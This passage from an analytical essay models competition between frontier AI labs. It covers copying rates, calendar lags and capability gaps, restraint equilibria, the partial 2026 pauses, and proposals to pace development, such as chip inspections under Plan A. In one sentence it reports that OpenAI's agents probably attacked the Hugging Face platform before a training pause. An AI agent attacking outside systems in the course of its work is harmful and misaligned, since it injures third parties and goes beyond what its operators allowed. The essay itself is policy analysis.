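The 18-month figure is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that labs choose the research share that produces it. The 69-month figure is a result of the model, but it depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the best common research share is 0.72 percent, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months. Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

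In this model, identical labs that all choose the same speed have no gap between them, but one opens if a single lab holds back. If that lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 46 percent and finish almost ten months before it. If it cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the rivals cut theirs to 35 percent and finish in 20 months, 49 months before the cautious lab. Even this larger cut lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 57 percent. Copying would shorten both lags, so the labs that learn the most from rivals would lose the least by slowing down.

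The model also suggests that open research would slow every lab. If labs published every finding immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the shared frontier, so the lab would bear the full danger of its own work. In practice, labs publish late and leave a lot out, so their releases would remove only part of the incentive to race.

### Leaders that wait for followers

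In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. A firm's top development speed is 1, and safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g. The firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

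If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). They race when the hazard is below that figure. When it is above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is unstable because each firm would rather slow down temporarily even if the other did not. Between these two thresholds, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, restraint becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5 and mutual racing becomes unstable above 1.

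When the leader shows restraint, the gap closes. The follower develops at full speed until it draws level, while the leader slows down or stops. Both then advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its advantage because keeping it would mean either continued danger or a rival that never stops racing. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever.

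Whether a leader waits or races depends on what it expects to happen when the follower catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a small leader gains from waiting if its rival will then cooperate. If the rival always races, waiting lowers the leader's payoff from 0.345 to 0.340 per unit of initial profit, so the leader races from the start.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after L months, it can cheat by working at full speed for that time and build a lead worth L(1 − g) months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. If a firm that chooses safety advances at half speed (g = 0.5), a four-month delay allows a two-month lead. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten the delay.

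Secrecy has the opposite effect in the 1983 patent model, where it keeps followers competing. In both models, a firm that can't see its rival's progress has to consider that the rival may be further along than it looks.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but prefers to stop second. If a firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, faster detection can lead it to wait for the rival to stop first, so the firms no longer stop early. Very fast detection restores early stopping. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster whatever they can observe.

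Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, after incidents rather than as part of an agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler compares the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

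OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. Anthropic described its own restrictions in a post in late August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had announced a broader pause after another incident.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Rank afterwards |
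|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Joint first in early September |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Joint first in early September |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No fixed end; restart tied to new safeguards | Google, then Anthropic, led in the autumn; OpenAI level with Anthropic on the ECI in November |

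The ranks for September and the autumn come from the Artificial Analysis index. Neither August pause made a lab lose its place near the top. OpenAI lost its share of first place after the September pause, but the leader often changes without any pause, and Google's new model would have competed for first place anyway.

These pauses are weak evidence about what happens when a leader stops. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about half a point on the ECI in two weeks. Scores are too uncertain to show so small a loss, and a lab would have to halt completely for about two months before its position clearly changed. OpenAI's August pause was shorter and covered only some of its training, so researchers could still plan experiments, write code and work on other stages.

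The timing also makes any effect of the August pauses hard to see, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of them and were based mostly on earlier work. Lost training time would affect later models, but by then a lab might have rearranged its projects to make up for it. Both leaders also held back in the same month, so neither gave the other a clear chance to pull ahead.

### Proposals to slow everyone together

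In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. OpenAI argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace.

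The same month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, extra safety effort leads labs to race harder, which cancels part of the reduction in risk.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that would bind every American lab. One would require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks some of the safety research would also raise capabilities, by about as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to them.

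In Gan's takeoff equation, limiting every lab to a 10 percent research share lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 28 without widening the leader's lead. A follower that starts six months late with half the leader's compute still finishes six months behind. With equal compute, it finishes 1.4 months behind instead of 2.4, because new chips have more time to shrink the original lag.

Another of the project's proposals would bar labs from using an AI model for research until nine months after it finished training. This would directly weaken the research feedback loop. It would also help followers, because any lab able to rent the leader's nine-month-old model would have an AI researcher as good as any the leader was allowed to use.

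One objection to an American halt is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in "raw capabilities" at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a halt. Both figures compare countries. An American lab that stopped on its own would have less time when, as is often the case, its nearest American rival is only weeks behind.

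The AI Futures Project therefore prefers an agreement with China. It calls its longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both countries would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other could inspect, and would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. No lab could legally pass the ceiling, so labs that reached it would be tied. China might accept because it is behind and a tie would improve its position.

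The United States would give up its lead, and the tie could not last forever. The plan assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make such a project easier to hide. Critics of the plan also doubt that controls on data centres would be enough, because someone might publish an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. A lab far below the ceiling could then use it to overtake everyone who kept to the agreement.

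## When gaps persist, close or widen

Compute, research cycles, AI research tools, copying and effort all affect a race through three numbers: the leader's speed v, the follower's own research speed a, and the copying rate d (δ in earlier sections). More chips or better AI researchers raise v for the leader and a for the follower. Publishing papers or selling a model raises d, and secrecy lowers it.

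If a, v and d stay constant, the follower settles at a calendar lag of (1 − a/v)/d months and a capability gap of (v − a)/d points, as the section on copying showed. In the cases below, the leader initially gains 1.25 ECI points a month, close to the frontier's recent pace. The other values are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

### Four cases

Suppose the follower does its own research at half the leader's speed and closes 10 percent of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at 6.25 points, or five months. At that distance, copying adds 0.625 points a month, just enough for the follower to keep pace.

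Now suppose the leader alone doubles its speed, perhaps because it has automated part of its research and the follower hasn't. The lag settles at 7.5 months and the gap at 18.75 points, three times what it was. The follower eventually matches the leader's new speed, but three-quarters of its progress now comes from copying.

If the leader also withholds its best models and this halves the copying rate, both figures double, to 15 months and 37.5 points. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need 28 months to catch up, compared with seven in the starting case.

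In the fourth case, the leader again doubles its speed, but the follower gets nearly the same tools, so its own research runs at 90 percent of the leader's new speed. With the copying rate back at 10 percent, the follower settles one month and 2.5 points behind, closer than before the acceleration.

So the same acceleration at the leading lab can produce a lag of one month or 15 months. If both labs double their speeds, the lag stays at five months but the gap doubles to 12.5 points, much as it would with identical feedback loops.

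A leader could extend its lead while slowing down. The AI Futures Project argues that American labs might end up further ahead of China if they slowed their research while rushing to improve security, because racing with weak security could let China steal powerful models soon after they appear. In the starting case, if the leader slows by a fifth and better security halves the copying rate, the lag rises from 5 months to 7.5 months and the gap from 6.25 points to 7.5 points. Slowing down without the extra security would reduce both the lag and the gap.

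### The months after a change

At a copying rate of 10 percent, half of any change in the capability gap happens in about seven months, and at 5 percent, in about 14. The leader's advantage in the third case would therefore take years to develop fully, and the three numbers would probably change again before then.

The calendar lag can also shrink at first, even as the leader pulls ahead. When the leader alone doubles its speed, the capability gap starts to widen at once, which gives the follower more to copy. The follower speeds up while it is still working through capability levels that the leader passed at its old pace, so its lag falls from five months to 4.2 over the first four months. After that, the follower reaches the levels that the leader passed at double speed, and the lag begins to grow. It returns to five months by month seven and reaches six by month twelve.

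The capability gap would have grown from 6.25 points to 10.5 by the time the lag was shortest. An observer who tracked only the lag would mistakenly think for months that the follower was catching up.

### Leads that never settle

Without copying, the lag never stabilizes for a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's. If the leader moves at 1.25 points a month and the follower at half that speed, each year the lag grows by six months and the gap by 7.5 points. Under the compute rule, however, growing compute eventually stabilizes the lag even without copying.

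Even a little copying is enough for the lag to settle eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)*, which models how AI developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, similarly argues that secret innovations could slow the catching up substantially, but that it continues in the long run as long as some progress is shared. The lag may take a very long time to settle, though. If the leader doubles its speed and the copying rate is only 1 percent a month, the lag settles at 75 months, and half of the change in the gap takes almost six years.

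A follower whose own research is faster than the leader's will overtake it. Suppose the leader in the starting case slows to 0.5 points a month, while the follower's own research adds 0.625. The follower draws level after 18 months and then has nobody ahead of it to copy. The old leader can now copy the follower, and if it does so at the same 10 percent rate, it settles two months behind.

A leader may be able to slow down a lot before a follower overtakes it. In Gan's accelerating model, the leader stays ahead as long as it uses at least 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, down from 50 percent at full speed. If it uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

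None of these cases yet includes the central claim of the compounding model, that being ahead makes a lab faster. We can add it by letting each point of lead raise the leader's speed by k points a month. The gap then changes each month by

v − a + (k − d)G,

where v is now the leader's speed without this bonus. The lead feeds on itself at rate k, and copying wears it down at rate d.

If k is 5 percent and d is 10 percent, copying wins. The gap settles at 12.5 points and the lag at 6.7 months. If k is 20 percent, the capability gap grows without limit and eventually doubles about every seven months. The lag still doesn't run away. It approaches

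ln(k/d) / (k − d),

which here is 6.9 months. The follower copies a fixed share of an exploding gap, so its own speed explodes as well.

A self-reinforcing advantage can therefore make the capability gap grow without limit while the lag stays under ten months. The lag keeps growing only if copying stops, keeps getting weaker, or reaches a limit, like the absorption limit Benhabib and Spiegel found evidence for among countries.

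Such a limit can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the follower can gain at most one point a month from copying. In the starting case it gains only 0.625 points a month this way, so the limit has no effect. If the leader alone then doubles its speed, the follower's total progress can reach only 1.625 points a month. Once its copying reaches the limit, the follower falls another 4.2 months behind every year.

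The table collects these results. Unless a row gives another value, the leader moves at 1.25 points a month, the follower's own research adds 0.625, and the copying rate is 10 percent. Sytsma's RAND model also has converging, stable and diverging outcomes, but for whole economies.

| Assumption | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 months | 6.25 points |
| Both labs double their speeds | 5 months | 12.5 points |
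| Leader alone doubles its speed | 7.5 months | 18.75 points |
| Leader alone doubles its speed, copying rate halves | 15 months | 37.5 points |
| Leader doubles its speed, follower's own research reaches 90% of it | 1 month | 2.5 points |
| Leader slows by a fifth, copying rate halves | 7.5 months | 7.5 points |
| Each point of lead adds 0.05 points a month to the leader's speed | 6.7 months | 12.5 points |
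| Each point of lead adds 0.2 points a month to the leader's speed | Approaches 6.9 months | Grows without limit |
| Leader alone doubles its speed, copying adds at most 1 point a month | Eventually grows 4.2 months a year | Eventually grows 10.5 points a year |
| No copying | Grows 6 months a year | Grows 7.5 points a year |
| Leader slows to 0.5 points a month | Follower overtakes after 18 months | Follower overtakes after 18 months |

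### Chance breakthroughs

Research doesn't advance at a steady speed. A lab may find an important new method by luck, or lose months to a failed training run. Such luck matters most when labs are nearly equal, because even a small gain or delay can then change their order.

Suppose the follower makes a chance breakthrough worth five points. In the starting case, it is still 1.25 points behind. In the fourth case, it was only 2.5 points behind, so it takes the lead and holds it for about seven months, until the other lab has copied enough to draw level. If it was 18.75 points behind, hardly anyone would notice the breakthrough. A larger breakthrough can overturn a larger lead. The first reasoning models raised the best score by more than 12 points in six months, which would have put the follower in the starting case ahead.

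Frequent small strokes of luck have a similar effect. Suppose they move the gap up or down by about one point in a typical month, and whichever lab is behind copies at 10 percent. The gap then varies around its settled value with a standard deviation of

1/√(2d),

or 2.2 points. A follower that is normally 6.25 points behind would be in first place only 0.3 percent of the time, and one that is normally 2.5 points behind about 13 percent of the time. Two equal labs would each lead half the time, so a record of who was first would mostly be a record of luck.

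A lucky breakthrough has less effect on the gap over time as the follower copies the leader. If copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month, half the effect is gone after seven months, while at 2 percent it takes almost three years. The effect can also last longer if the follower does less research as it falls behind. With copying at 10 percent, if the follower cuts its own research by 0.05 points a month for every point it is behind, half the effect takes 14 months to disappear.

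The frontier seems to be getting more crowded. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find this in data from the voting site LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Chance should therefore decide first place more often than it used to.

Labs with similar overall scores can still have lasting leads in particular fields. In one example from Raman and colleagues, one lab gets four times as much capability as the other from the same investment in the first field, and the other lab has the same advantage in the second. Each lab then invests only in its stronger field and has no reason to close the gap in the field where it is behind.

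### What a steady lag leaves open

A five-month lag is consistent with many combinations of copying and independent research. If the leader advances 1.25 points a month, the follower could make half of its progress through its own research and close 10 percent of the gap each month by copying. It could also make a fifth of its progress independently and copy at 16 percent, or four-fifths and copy at 4 percent. Measuring the capability gap as well doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the gap is the lag multiplied by the leader's speed, or 6.25 points in all three.

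Ten years of a steady five-month lag would fit all three combinations as well as one year does, so we can tell them apart only if something changes.

| | Mostly copying | Half copying | Mostly own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research, points a month | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Copying rate per month | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| Lag at the start | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Gap three months after the leader stops | 3.3 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
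| Catch-up time after the leader stops | 10 months | 7 months | 5.6 months |
| Gap one year after the copying rate halves | 10.1 points | 9.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Gap one year after the leader alone doubles its speed | 12.9 points | 15.0 points | 18.2 points |

A follower may move faster when it is further behind because the problems it still has to solve are easier. Raman and colleagues find that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors. Copying could explain this, but so could diminishing returns to investment, which can produce convergence in their theoretical model even though it includes no copying. Luck can create the same pattern, since a lab with an unusually low score in one category will probably do better next time even if it learns nothing from others.

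### Observations that could settle it

A complete halt by the leader would show which followers mostly copy and which do their own research, but only if it lasted a long time, until the followers had nearly caught up. After three months, the gaps in the table range only from 2.7 to 3.3 points. That range is smaller than the error in the scores, so nobody could tell the followers apart.

The contrast is larger in Gan's accelerating model. All the followers below start six months behind and keep pace with the leader until it halts.

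| Share of initial progress from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |

A test would need a real halt by the leader of at least six months while the follower kept releasing models. The leader would also have to stop publishing useful research, or the follower would still have something new to copy. The short, partial pauses of 2026 and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year for China cannot provide this evidence.

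Another test comes when the leader withholds its models, which reduces copying but doesn't make the follower's own research problems harder. The public lag is a poor guide then, so the follower's own pace is a more useful measure. If the copying rate suddenly halves, the follower in the table that mostly copies immediately loses 0.5 points a month, or 40 percent of its speed, while the one that mostly does its own research loses only 10 percent.

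Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after an estimated 114-day delay. If the delay had halved copying throughout, the follower that relied on copying would have lost nearly two points, only a little more than the error in the scores. The follower probably lost less, because it could still copy from other leading labs. The effect would be clear only if all the leading labs withheld their best models, or blocked distillation, for a year or more.

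A sudden speedup by the leader alone would be more informative than either. A year later, the gaps in the table differ by more than five points, enough for an index to detect. But it would be hard to confirm that the follower's own research hadn't sped up too.

Researchers could also compare labs that already have different amounts of compute. Under the compute rule, if nobody copied, the lag would keep rising as the leader's compute advantage grew. If followers copied 10 percent of the gap each month, the lag would level off below ten months. The second row below assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. It also leaves out the help that growing compute gives followers, which would shorten these lags further.

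| Leader's compute advantage | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag without copying | 5 months | 10 months | 17 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| Lag with a 10% copying rate | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months |

Chinese labs with a tenth to a twentieth of a leading American lab's compute are about seven months behind. Under the same assumptions, that implies a copying rate of 10 or 11 percent a month. If research speed is instead proportional to compute, the rate is 13 or 14 percent. Both estimates rest on one observation and count any skill at using chips well as copying. We would need data from several labs with known compute budgets to tell whether the lag levels off.

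Such a comparison has to use the compute of individual labs. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind, although the United States has five times as much compute. It explains this by saying that both countries divide their chips among many companies, so China could catch up by concentrating its own in one project. That is a good reason to distrust national totals, but it doesn't explain the short lag. By the group's own figures, OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so the ratio between those labs is at least as large as that between the countries. Unless DeepSeek copied other labs or did research much more efficiently, the compute rule would still predict a lag of 12 to 17 months.

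Records from inside the labs would be the most direct evidence. Burtsev lists what researchers would have to measure over several development cycles, including how much one organisation's improvement helps another, which is close to the copying rate. Outside auditors with access to unreleased models, like those the AI Futures Project proposes, could also measure the leader's true speed without waiting for it to publish.
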